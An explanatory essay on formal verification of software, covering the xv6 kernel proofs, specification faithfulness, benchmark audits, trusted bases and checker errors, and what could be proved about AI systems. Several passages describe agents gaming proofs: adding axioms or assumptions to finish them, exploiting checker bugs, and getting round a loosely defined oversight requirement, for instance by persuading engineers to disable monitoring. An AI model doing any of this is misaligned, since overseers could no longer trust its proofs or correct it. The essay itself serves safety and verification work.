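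When agents were free to write the code, they could sometimes replace a complicated algorithm with a simple one that met the same specification and was easier to verify. But on harder repositories, their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere.

These results are from August 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The failures are what one would expect from the xv6 project, which also depended on facts shared across the whole program. In that project, people designed the shared facts and agents did most of the remaining work. If agents learn to design these facts too, verification will need much less expert time. Higher scores on the hardest Vero repositories would be a good early sign that agents are learning to do this.

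### Specifications that a computer can generate

For some tasks, people may not have to write a specification for each program. When someone translates a program into another language, the requirement is always that the new version should do what the old one did. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a system that uses this requirement to generate a specification from any Rocq source, then has agents write a Lean translation and prove it equivalent.

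The developers tried it on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and reasoning about programs. Agents translated 1,237 of its 1,276 statements without human help. Six very difficult statements blocked the other 39. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the job would have taken 2.75 years by hand and claims a 350-fold speed-up. That claim relies on the developers' own guess about the manual work, and textbook exercises are much smaller than real programs. Still, 15 hours of human work is impressive for a result with about 215,000 lines of proof.

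The developers treated two statements as equivalent only if each could be converted into the other and back without losing anything, and if their structures matched, with each part of one equivalent to the corresponding part of the other. The first requirement is the usual definition of equivalence for data types. Any two true statements meet it, so without the second requirement, "1 = 1" would count as a correct translation of "this compiler is correct".

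Size was a problem here too, because more than 90 percent of the statements depend on earlier ones. When an agent had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, each additional dependency cut the number of successes by about two-thirds, and no agent succeeded with more than nine dependencies. The developers solved this by giving agents verified translations of the earlier statements, so that each task covered only one new statement. The xv6 project similarly divided its work into one specification and one proof per function.

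Theorem Labs expects the approach to extend to optimising and reorganising code, where the new version should also behave like the old one. If it does, the human work of writing specifications does not have to grow with the amount of code. But code proved to behave like the original keeps every bug in the original. A verified translation of the old xv6 would still lose file records, and its grep would still stop at the first line longer than its buffer.

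## Turning a requirement in ordinary language into a formal statement

A program translated from another can take its specification from the original. Most new programs have no original, so somebody has to write a formal statement of what people want, and a proof checker cannot check whether the statement matches what they want. This is the main difference between verifying software and formalizing mathematics. Gonthier's team started with a statement that every group theorist already accepted, while people who verify software usually have to write their own.

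### From odd order to human oversight

The Coq proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem includes two versions of the theorem's statement. One uses the project's own library, and the other, called "stripped", uses only elementary definitions. To check the stripped version, a reader has to look up five terms: the group axioms, a group, a finite group of order n, an odd number and a solvable group. Algebra textbooks define all of these, so many people could spot a mistake.

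Even here a definition can be surprising. The Lean version assumes that G is finite and that `Nat.card G`, the number of its elements, is odd. Mathlib sets `Nat.card` to 0 for infinite groups, and 0 is even, so the assumption that G is finite is redundant. In a theorem about groups of even order, dropping that assumption would extend the theorem to every infinite group.

The theorem that Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved about the xv6 kernel concerns the text on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the machine may print only `hello world` in reply. That is the simple version, and the full one needs exceptions:

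| What the user does | What the console may show |
|---|---|
| Types `echo hello world` | `hello world`, or an error message such as `exec echo failed` |
| Runs an unverified program in the sandbox | Anything, until the machine restarts |
| Types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell | Anything, even after a restart |

The sandbox exception may look too generous, but a program in the sandbox can still write to the console. It could print a fake shell prompt, so nobody can rely on what the screen shows until the next restart. In all these cases the kernel still keeps its own internal rules. If h is the history of everything typed and printed, the part about output has the form

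disciplined(h) → legal(h)

where "disciplined" means that the user typed only commands the theorem covers.

This statement depends on 630 definitions, which take up 4,627 lines, and on a processor model of 21,212 lines. Only 1,591 of the 4,627 lines describe what the console may show. Most of the others describe memory and devices.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to choose this statement themselves. They picked console output because it is visible from outside and depends on nearly everything in the kernel, and they stress that they proved this precise claim, not a vague one that xv6 is free of bugs. Some of the content reflects decisions other people might have made differently. For example, the repaired version of the search program grep never reports a match on a line of 1,023 bytes or more, so any specification it meets has to allow this.

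The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of AI development. One could try to state this requirement in the same form as the console theorem: no action in any possible run of the system undermines appropriate human oversight. Each term in that statement would then need a definition.

A formal statement has to define *oversight* as a list of mechanisms, because a proof can only show that something definite is preserved. The ability to stop the system is an obvious candidate, and it can be defined as a requirement that the agent's processes execute at most a thousand more instructions after a stop command reaches the machine. This requirement does not cover a copy of the agent on another machine unless the formal model includes that machine too. People also oversee AI by reading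 logs and retraining models, but the theorem covers these mechanisms only if they are on the list.

The word *human* is hard to formalize because a computer receives only bytes. The closest formal substitute for a human's command is probably a command signed with a particular cryptographic key. Under that definition, oversight depends only on who has the key, so it would include a thief who has the key and exclude an engineer who has lost it.

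We could leave *appropriate* undefined and prove the theorem for every possible meaning. But one possible meaning is that all oversight is appropriate, so the system would have to submit to anyone who can send a valid command, including the thief. A fixed list of authorised people and permitted commands avoids this, but somebody then has to make every judgement in advance, and the list loses the original word's ability to cover cases that nobody listed.

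*Undermine* is the hardest word to formalize. If it means only deleting logs or blocking stop commands, the agent could meet the requirement and still persuade an engineer to switch off the monitoring. A broader definition would compare how well people can oversee the system with how well they could have if it had acted differently. That would require a formal model of how people behave. It would also forbid too much, since an agent that writes ten thousand lines of useful code leaves its reviewers less time for everything else. Somebody would have to decide how much loss of oversight is acceptable.

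The *current phase* is an assumption of the theorem, and a careless definition of it could make the theorem worthless. Suppose the phase ends when a certain setting changes, and the agent can change that setting. The agent could then end the phase and do anything without violating the theorem.

This leaves a theorem about stop commands signed with a given key and sent to given machines. It could be well worth proving, though it is mostly about the operating system, and an agent that never does anything would satisfy it. It is also much narrower than the sentence in the constitution. Anthropic did not write that sentence for a proof checker. Much of the constitution gives reasons that the model is supposed to apply to situations Anthropic did not foresee.

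### Faithfulness and vacuity

A formal statement is faithful if it means what its authors intended. Here is an unfaithful specification of a sorting program f, in Lean:

```
def Sorts (f : List ℤ → List ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

As in the earlier sorting example, a program that always returns the empty list meets the requirement that its output be sorted. The formal statement must also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, which Lean writes as `(f xs).Perm xs`. Requiring "the same elements" is too weak if it means only that every number in one list also occurs in the other, because a program could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

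A vacuous theorem is true but guarantees nothing useful, for example because its assumptions exclude the cases that matter. A theorem that a program correctly sorts every list with fewer than zero items is vacuous because no such list exists. That flaw is easy to see, but a vacuous theorem in the xv6 project went unnoticed for some time.

This theorem was supposed to show that the file system survives power failures. But it assumed that the machine started after every reboot with a fresh copy of the original disk image, rather than the disk as the crash had left it, so it did not cover any damage the crash had done. The proof contained no mistake, so the proof checker accepted it.

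An agent had recorded the problem in a design document, as one bullet point in a long list of low-level details that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent whether all the work in progress was complete, so that they could archive the documents. They expected a yes, but the agent answered that file-system crash safety was unfinished because the theorem was vacuous. In the final version, the disk keeps its contents when the power goes off.

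Formalisation can also expose mistakes made on paper. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, written in May 2026 by a student in the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), describes one. The student had submitted a paper about rounding numbers on computers and wanted to confirm its eight theorems, so Claude Opus 4.7 translated them into Lean and tried to prove them. Several were about rounding to odd. When a number lies between two that the computer can represent, this method picks the one whose last binary digit is 1, which makes it safer to round the result again.

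The student noticed that the agent had added assumptions to some theorems and asked it to remove them. After several failed attempts, the agent produced a counterexample. The paper had not fully defined rounding to odd, and the agent had guessed wrongly about some corner cases. The student and a coauthor completed the definition and excluded one number format.

The agent then found another counterexample, in formats with only one digit of precision. Every number except zero in these formats has 1 as its only significant digit, so two neighbouring numbers can both count as odd, and the rule does not determine which one to use. The theorem did need an extra assumption, but a weaker one than the agent had first added. The work took nearly two days and more than 5,000 lines of Lean. The student concluded that an expert still has to judge whether the statements are right.

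The failed proof revealed the rounding error, but the crash-safety theorem was dangerous because its proof succeeded. People generally notice early when a specification demands too much, because nobody can prove that the program meets it. A specification that demands too little makes the proof easier, so an agent that adds assumptions to finish a proof is making the kind of error that people are less likely to notice.

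Specifications inside a large proof have some protection against being too weak, because other proofs rely on them. In xv6, a function called iget takes a number and returns the file record with that number. An obvious specification, that iget returns a record in use, was too weak for the proofs of the functions that call it, so it had to change. Another process might have deleted the file in the meantime and reused its number, in which case the record would belong to the wrong file. No later proof relies on the final theorem, so its readers have to find any weakness in it themselves.

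### Statements written by somebody else

One precaution is to take the statement from someone who is not writing the proof. After Ishida's agents proved the odd order theorem in Lean, they submitted the proof to the benchmark lean-eval, whose organisers had written their own statement of the theorem. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, the benchmark keeps that statement in a trusted file, separate from the files that the solver edits. A program called comparator then compares the submission with the trusted file and, according to Reservoir, guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the proof checker.

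This prevents some simple ways of cheating. Rute (2025) warned other Lean users that an AI could make a proof look convincing when it was not, perhaps by declaring inconsistent assumptions somewhere above the theorem. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof would establish nothing. Rute added that this had been rare so far.

A comparator cannot check whether the challenge is right. It still helps, because a short challenge file is easier to review than a long proof, and because the person who wrote the file had nothing to gain from making the proof easy. lean-eval's organisers review every new problem and want each to need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib.

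A formal statement can also be written before anyone has a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so Loeffler and Stoll could not have adjusted the statement to suit that proof.

Mathematical requirements can also be hard to state formally. Some problems ask for an answer instead of a proof, such as the value of a sum. A solver could answer that the sum equals itself, which is true but useless. People want a "closed form", but Axiom's *verify_proof*, the documentation of a tool that compares Lean proofs with given statements, says that what counts as one is "perhaps a philosophical question". The tool does not try to check whether an answer is in closed form.

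Most software has no independently written formal statement of its requirements. The requirements for a payroll system, for example, are in contracts, emails and the memories of the people who run it, and no other organisation has a reason to formalise them. The exceptions tend to be things many organisations share, such as a processor design or a programming language. In the xv6 project, the processor model came from RISC-V International, but the researchers had to write the description of what the shell may print themselves.

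### The objection of 1979

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis saw a deeper problem than the constant revision of software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read the proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not because somebody has derived it step by step from axioms. This process tends to expose mistakes.

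DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody reads proofs about programs for pleasure or builds on them, because they are long and dull and each concerns only one program. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They doubted that the programmer should feel much more confident in the code. They also pointed out that requirements begin as informal ideas and programs are formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other informally.

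The usual reply is that a machine can check what nobody wants to read, and for the proofs themselves this has held up very well. The imaginary proof had about 67 lines for each line of code and the xv6 development has 240, and the proof checker checks every one of them. Few people have read all of the Coq proof of the odd order theorem, but mathematicians trust it.

The reply does not help with the statement, which somebody still has to read carefully. The absence of readers matters less than it did in 1979 if people need to read only the statement. A few definitions about groups are easy to check, but checking the console theorem's 4,627 lines is a serious task that outsiders have far less reason to take on.

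Specifications that many people use get something like the scrutiny that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the RISC-V model when they could not complete a proof about page tables. In the model, when a core recorded that a program had used a page, it did not check whether the page's entry was still valid, so it could bring back an entry that another core had just removed. The model's developers agreed it was a mistake. Using a specification in a proof can expose its errors, much as using a theorem can expose errors in the theorem, but this happens mainly to the parts that different projects share.

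### Specifications in benchmarks

Benchmarks for verified programming contain specifications that experts wrote and published, so they give some idea of how often people get specifications wrong. The benchmarks also measure how well models write specifications, and those results have changed quickly.

When *VERINA* appeared in 2025, writing proofs was clearly harder for models than writing code or specifications. On 189 small tasks in Lean, the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent and sound and complete specifications for 52.3 percent, but completed only 4.9 percent of the proofs.

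CLEVER, another benchmark from 2025, has 161 tasks adapted from a well-known set of short programming exercises. The model reads a description in English, writes a formal specification and must prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference written by a person. It must then write the program and prove that it meets the reference specification. In the original tests, models completed all of these steps for only one task.

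In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the CLEVER tests with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result rose from 1 task to 59. The main obstacle turned out to be the benchmark, where Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

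Of the 80 errors, 48 were common mistakes in writing Lean. The most frequent, in 15 tasks, was to write "the input is valid and the output is right" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is right". Unless every input is valid, no program can satisfy the first version. Another 12 specifications had symbols grouped wrongly, like reading 2 + 3 × 4 as 20. In 21 tasks, the reference specification was based on a misreading of the English description.

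Two of the 161 tasks were infeasible because they depended on open conjectures, one of them about the Collatz sequence. In 13 tasks outside the 80, the English description reasonably supported both the reference and a different reading, most often because it did not say what should happen at the edge of the permitted inputs.

Models seem to have done better than the people. With some general guidance, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 157 of the 161 tasks, but it could prove only 56 of these equivalent to the reference. It attributed two failures to errors in its own specifications. Claude made these judgements itself, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work and found its arguments reliable. The tasks are also very small, and models have probably seen the original exercises in training.

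The agents often proved programs correct against wrong specifications. Claude did this for 34 of the flawed reference specifications, and GPT-5.4 for 33. Each time, the proof checker accepted a proof that a program did something other than what the English description asked for. Comparing the flawed references with other specifications exposed most of them, while trying to write a verified program exposed only about half.

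*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results. It gave agents Python programs and asked for a complete Lean version of each, with theorems and proofs. All the files that Codex and Claude Code wrote were valid Lean. But their theorems scored at most 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they matched those that human curators had chosen, and no system scored above 0.156.

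These scores are hard to interpret. Another language model estimated the match, and when Miranda and colleagues compared a similar automatic judge with five human raters, they agreed only moderately. An agent can also prove true and useful theorems that differ from the ones the curators chose, and the CLEVER audit gives reason not to assume that the reference is right. Still, when a specification is written from code, it can end up restating the program, which the curators tried to avoid. The program then meets the specification whether or not it does what people want.

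### Testing specifications and writing several

A specification can be tested even if few people will read it. The simplest method is to collect inputs with outputs that everyone agrees are right or wrong, then check whether the specification accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. Another group did something similar with CLEVER, using automatically generated examples, and flagged 18 tasks, according to Sosso and colleagues. The audit found 80 flawed references, so this kind of testing probably missed most of them.

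A machine can find some impossible specifications without being told what anyone intended. *WybeCoder* (2026) let agents prove that no program could meet a specification, and most of the models tested did so for 12 of the specifications in VERINA. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring at least one working program that provably meets each specification. That would rule out impossible specifications, but weak ones would still pass easily.

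Testing a formal model works better when there is something real to compare it with. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs, ran them on an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and checked whether their formal model allowed the same results. They found 35 discrepancies. In one serious case, their model of the disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and the proofs that depended on it. No such reference exists for "appropriate human oversight", although people could collect cases on which they agree and test a definition against those.

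Another option is to have several people or models write the specification separately and try to prove the versions equivalent. Where the proof fails, the versions disagree, and somebody can examine the difference. This is roughly how the CLEVER audit found so many errors. When GPT-5.4 and Kimi made the same comparisons, they attributed the disagreement to the reference in 77 of the 81 tasks where the audit had found a faulty reference or supporting definition.

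Agreement between separately written specifications is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because different people can make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently from one set of requirements, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In the CLEVER audit, some of the agent's specifications matched a flawed reference because they contained the same error. Two specifications can also match because no program can meet either one. CLEVER counts specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other, which is trivially true in that case.

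Separate versions also cannot show which reading people wanted. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write every reasonable interpretation of 105 task descriptions, and only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced were provably equivalent to the reference. If even a short exercise has that many readings, several teams formalising "appropriate human oversight" would almost certainly disagree. Comparing their versions would show exactly where they differ, perhaps over who may order a shutdown, but choosing between them would be a policy decision.

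## What has to be trusted when a program has been proved correct

Even with the right specification, a proof applies to a running program only if certain unproved things are also right. Computer scientists call these things the trusted base. For a theorem in pure mathematics, it is short. Anyone who believes the Coq proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem is trusting the proof checker and the statement with its definitions. A verified program depends on these and usually on four other things as well:

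| Part | Needed for a theorem | Needed for a running program | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | Yes | Yes | They mean something other than what people intended |
| Proof checker and axioms | Yes | Yes | The checker accepts an invalid proof, or the axioms contradict each other |
| Compiler or extractor | No | Yes | The machine code behaves differently from the program in the proof |
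| Runtime | No | Yes | The support code that every program in the language uses has a bug |
| Hardware model | No | Yes | A real processor or disk does something the model rules out |
| Neighbouring unverified code | No | Yes | It crashes, or passes on data that the proof assumed could not occur |

An extractor is a tool that translates a program out of a proof assistant into an ordinary programming language.

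The consequences of an error also differ. If a proof checker has a bug, people can fix it and recheck the old proofs, but a program has to work every time it runs, and an attacker can look for the weakest part of its trusted base.

### A verified compression library

In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the non-profit organisation that develops Lean had Claude write a readable Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude ran the Lean version on zlib's existing tests and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The size limit was there only to make the proof easier. In the version Lean's developers showed in a talk in June, whoever calls the function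 sets the limit.

In April, another programmer tested the library, called lean-zip, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first deleted all the theorems and documentation so that the testing agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent, also Claude, then fuzzed the library, running it on automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Its 16 fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 test files by hand, based on flaws that people had found in zlib.

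The verified code had no memory errors. Claude found one in Lean's runtime, which could reserve too little memory for an array and then write past the end of it. This is more serious than a bug in lean-zip, because every Lean program that uses such arrays depends on the same code. The other flaw was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the structure of a ZIP file. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser. It did not check a size that it read from the file, so a bad file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

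The theorem accounts for only part of this result, which the post takes as a remarkable success for verification. Lean is designed to prevent memory errors in all code written in it, verified or not, and the unverified parser had no memory errors of its own. The theorem is about compression and doesn't refer to memory. The tools Claude used mostly detect crashes and misuse of memory, so they might well have missed a wrong answer from a program that otherwise ran normally.

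For the same reason, proving a similar theorem about the parser would not necessarily have prevented the crash. Lean treats a function as a mathematical object that always has enough memory. A proof that the parser never requests too much memory would need a specification that limits its memory use.

### Earlier searches for bugs in verified software

A test of the CompCert compiler is better evidence for proof, because it checked what CompCert's theorem guarantees. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

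CompCert also had wrong-code bugs, but they came from parts that its developers had not verified. After the developers fixed these bugs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code. Yang and colleagues found many bugs in the other compilers' optimisation stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's, which its developers had proved correct.

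One of the CompCert problems was in its hardware model. Some instructions on the PowerPC processor have room for only a 16-bit number, but the model did not include this limit. CompCert could therefore be proved correct and still produce an instruction that does not exist on the real processor. In this case the assembler, the tool that turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected the invalid instruction.

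*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. None were in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

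For example, one system, Chapar, was proved correct on the assumption that the network never delivers the same message twice. But Chapar sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent.

Both studies found that proof worked very well where people had applied it. They also show that verified programs should be tested at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for this boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

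### Getting rid of the compiler

One way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert. Another is to compile the program with an ordinary compiler and then prove that its output for that program matches the source, as researchers did for seL4 after the original proof about its C code.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided having to trust the compiler by proving theorems directly about the compiled bytes of xv6. If GCC had compiled a function wrongly in a way that made its theorem false, the proof would have failed. They still have to trust a Python script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq, but the script is far simpler than a compiler.

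Their trusted base also includes Rocq's proof checker, the command that lists the axioms a theorem uses, the translation of the official RISC-V processor description into Rocq, and the researchers' own models of shared memory, devices and power failures.

The translation step can introduce errors. When an agent moved the xv6 proofs to Lean, it found that the tool that translates the processor description into Lean handled "and" and "or" incorrectly. The original language does not evaluate B in "A and B" if A is false, but the Lean version evaluated both, which matters if evaluating B changes something. The researchers corrected the tool.

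Sometimes the compiler is harder to trust than a smaller tool written for one purpose. Lean's developers give the example of SampCert, which Amazon uses to protect privacy in shared data. SampCert adds carefully chosen random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Its developers wrote their own extractor, so they have to trust the extractor but not the Lean compiler.

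The program's developers wanted a proof about the actual computation because of a flaw in older privacy software. That software's guarantee rested on mathematics about real numbers, but computers round those numbers. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that rounding in the random noise added to protect privacy could break the guarantee.

### Testing the model of the hardware

The error that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in the official RISC-V model was a fairly safe kind. The model allowed too much, so they could not complete their proof until they had fixed it. Updating to the fixed version took 10.9 hours of agent time, partly because it included other changes to the model.

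A model that excludes something real hardware can do is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed even though the kernel fails on that hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran tests on an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor to look for this kind of error.

Each test is a short sequence of instructions that leaves its result in a 4-kilobyte page of memory. The researchers had to prove in Rocq that the model could produce each result they observed. This is harder when several cores compete for the same memory, because one test can have several possible results, and the proof has to give an order of events that leads to the observed result.

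These tests led to a major change in the model of shared memory. In the original model, every write became visible to all cores immediately. But the emulator produced results that were impossible under this rule, because it ran on an ordinary PC processor, which can briefly delay a write before other cores see it. The researchers changed the model to allow such delays and adapted the proofs.

After a program changed its own instructions, the physical board, unlike the emulator, kept executing the old ones until it received a command to reload them. The model now allows this behavior. xv6 lacks a command to clear the instruction cache, and testing it only on the emulator would never have shown the effects.

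The proof also exposed a bug that testing on the emulator had missed. RISC-V processors can either update certain page-table records themselves or leave this to the kernel. Under the standard, they start by leaving it to the kernel, but the emulator starts by updating the records itself. xv6 relied on the emulator's behaviour, so it would have failed on a processor that follows the standard.

The board has no disk of the kind xv6 uses, so the researchers could compare their disk model only with the emulator. Their memory model also permits less reordering than the RISC-V standard does, so a processor could meet the standard and still do something the theorem does not cover.

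### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proofs cannot guarantee what a computer will do. The word "program" can mean an abstract structure, like an algorithm written on paper, or something loaded into a physical machine, where it causes events. Mathematicians can prove theorems about the abstract structure, but only observation can show what the physical thing causes, since any part of the machine might be faulty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility."

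Ten computer scientists objected in a letter to the journal that verification researchers had never promised certainty about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that Fetzer had described a problem with all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge proves something about an idealised bridge and relies on experience to judge whether the real one is similar enough.

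It is fair to say that Fetzer was right about the logic and that Barwise's reply limits what follows from it.

A proof about xv6 shows that the kernel behaves as specified if the machine behaves like the model. As Fetzer said, whether it does has to be tested by experiment. But the same experiments support every program that people verify against that model, whereas tests of one program provide little evidence about the next.

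Some people in the field have promised certainty, and some still do. De Moura's post describes its goal as software that is "mathematically guaranteed correct", but the theorem about lean-zip could not cover the runtime underneath it.

### Errors in the proof checker

Proofs in mathematics and proofs about software both depend on the proof checker. According to Lean's release notes (2026), its developers fixed errors found in its proof checker that year and promised more testing and more independent checkers.

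Carneiro (2024) explains in *Lean4Lean* why such errors occur even in a small program. Nobody reported one in the checker of Lean 3, the previous version. For Lean 4, the developers added features to make the checker faster and more convenient, and these introduced some errors. Ordinary testing rarely finds such errors because they tend to be in cases the developers never thought of.

Carneiro also recommends that other people write the checker again from scratch, so that a mistake in one version is less likely to be in the other. Lean4Lean is such a checker, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official checker.

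The other safeguard is to prove the checker correct. Carneiro has verified parts of Lean4Lean, which exposed an error in the official checker, but the theory does not yet fully cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define things like numbers and lists. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's also implies that Lean cannot prove its own logic consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. Carneiro had earlier proved the logic consistent on paper by assuming standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. POPL's conference talk announcement, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), reports that as of January 2026 nobody had formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

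Independent checkers have multiplied much faster than verified ones. Lean's developers run a public comparison called the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 entries in late November 2026, including two official versions. The entries are written in languages that include Rust, Haskell and COBOL. The arena tests each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official checker handled all of these correctly, but nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Lean4Lean accepted no invalid proofs but rejected a few valid ones, which is the safer mistake.

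Twenty-five of the checkers in the arena accept all of Mathlib, so an error in one of them is very unlikely to mean that Mathlib's theorems are false.

Independent programs can still have the same flaw, as Knight and Leveson found with their students' programs. According to Lean's release notes, both the official checker and nanoda, an independent one, accepted a false proof. The developers believe a third checker, Lean4Lean, would have rejected it. Using three checkers is therefore safer than using two, provided their authors did not copy the same idea from one another.

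### When an AI system writes the proof

A mathematician usually comes across an error in a checker by accident, and will probably notice that the theorem is absurd or the proof suspiciously short. An AI agent may make thousands of attempts and keep whatever the checker accepts. One of the agents working on xv6 added an axiom when it could not finish a proof, and an agent might rely on an error in the checker in the same way, without intending to deceive anyone. People are also less likely to notice the error, because hardly anyone reads a million-line proof.

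An agent that wanted a false proof accepted could search for errors in the checker. Two checkers with unrelated errors protect well against accidents, but less well against somebody who studies both. The protection is weakest if the same AI system wrote the program, the proof and the checkers.

De Moura therefore argues that the checker should be small enough for people to read in full and separate from the AI that writes the code. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* adds that a company selling both the AI and the verification would have a conflict of interest. De Moura develops Lean and so benefits if people accept this argument, but it is sound. A buyer who can run a checker from another source does not have to take the company's word that a proof is valid.

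These precautions take little work compared with writing the proof. Comparator, the program that lean-eval uses to compare a submission with the original statement, can run nanoda in addition to the official checker if the user changes one setting, according to its page on Reservoir. In the arena, the official checker takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest independent one takes about one minute.

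## Which claims about AI systems could be proved

With current methods, an AI company could prove a good deal about the computers its models run on and some things about the code that trains and runs them. Proofs about the models themselves are much more limited, although most worries about AI concern what the models will do.

### Isolation, encryption and access to weights

The seL4 and xv6 proofs show that people can verify isolation on real kernels. If a company ran an agent on such a kernel, the agent could not overwrite the memory of the program monitoring it, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The guarantee holds however capable the agent is, and proving it doesn't require understanding the agent's goals.

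Verified cryptography is already in everyday use. Firefox includes code from HACL*, a library verified in F*, and Chrome includes elliptic-curve arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography, a code generator proved correct in Coq. These proofs show that the code computes the right function. The encryption's security also depends on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and an AI that found a fast way to solve them could break verified encryption as easily as any other. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, but cryptographers usually assume, rather than prove, that their encryption cannot be broken.

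Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can run it without the company's safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model and its weights leaked within a week. A proof that the computer met this specification would not have helped, because whoever leaked the weights probably had valid credentials.

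A limit on outgoing data would also work against insiders, and it is just as easy to specify. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up two terabytes. If a verified network device never sends out more than a gigabyte a day, copying the model through it would take 2,000 days, or 500 if the thief compressed the model to a quarter of its size. The limit would still allow a great deal of text conversation each day. The theorem would not rule out someone carrying the model out on a disk.

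### Training and inference code

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), by Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill, describes Certigrad, a small machine-learning system with a correctness proof in Lean. Training relies on gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Certigrad estimates gradients from random samples, and the theorem is that these estimates are correct on average. A model trained with Certigrad performed about as well as the same model trained with TensorFlow, a standard framework.

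Such a proof is useful because bugs in training code are hard to notice. A model trained with slightly wrong gradients often still learns, but less well.

The Certigrad theorem is about real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so their results can vary. Somebody has to prove that the rounding error in a very long calculation stays within what the specification allows.

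People who use a model on somebody else's computer might want a guarantee about each answer. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. This kind of proof is a cryptographic certificate for one run, unlike a theorem about all runs. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that certifies a language model layer by layer. It projects that checking a certificate would take about 30 seconds on 12 processor threads for a network with 12 layers and the same width as GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The certificate shows that the company did not substitute a cheaper model, but the answer could still be bad.

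### What people have proved about trained networks

The most common theorem about a trained network is that small changes to an input do not change the output. For an image classifier f and an image x, it has the form

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f(x′) = f(x)

where xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel and ε is the largest permitted change.

There are far too many such images to test, so verifiers (here, programs that try to prove or refute these statements automatically) calculate with ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. A verifier calculates such ranges for every layer. If they show that the score of the right class always stays above the others, the verifier has proved the statement.

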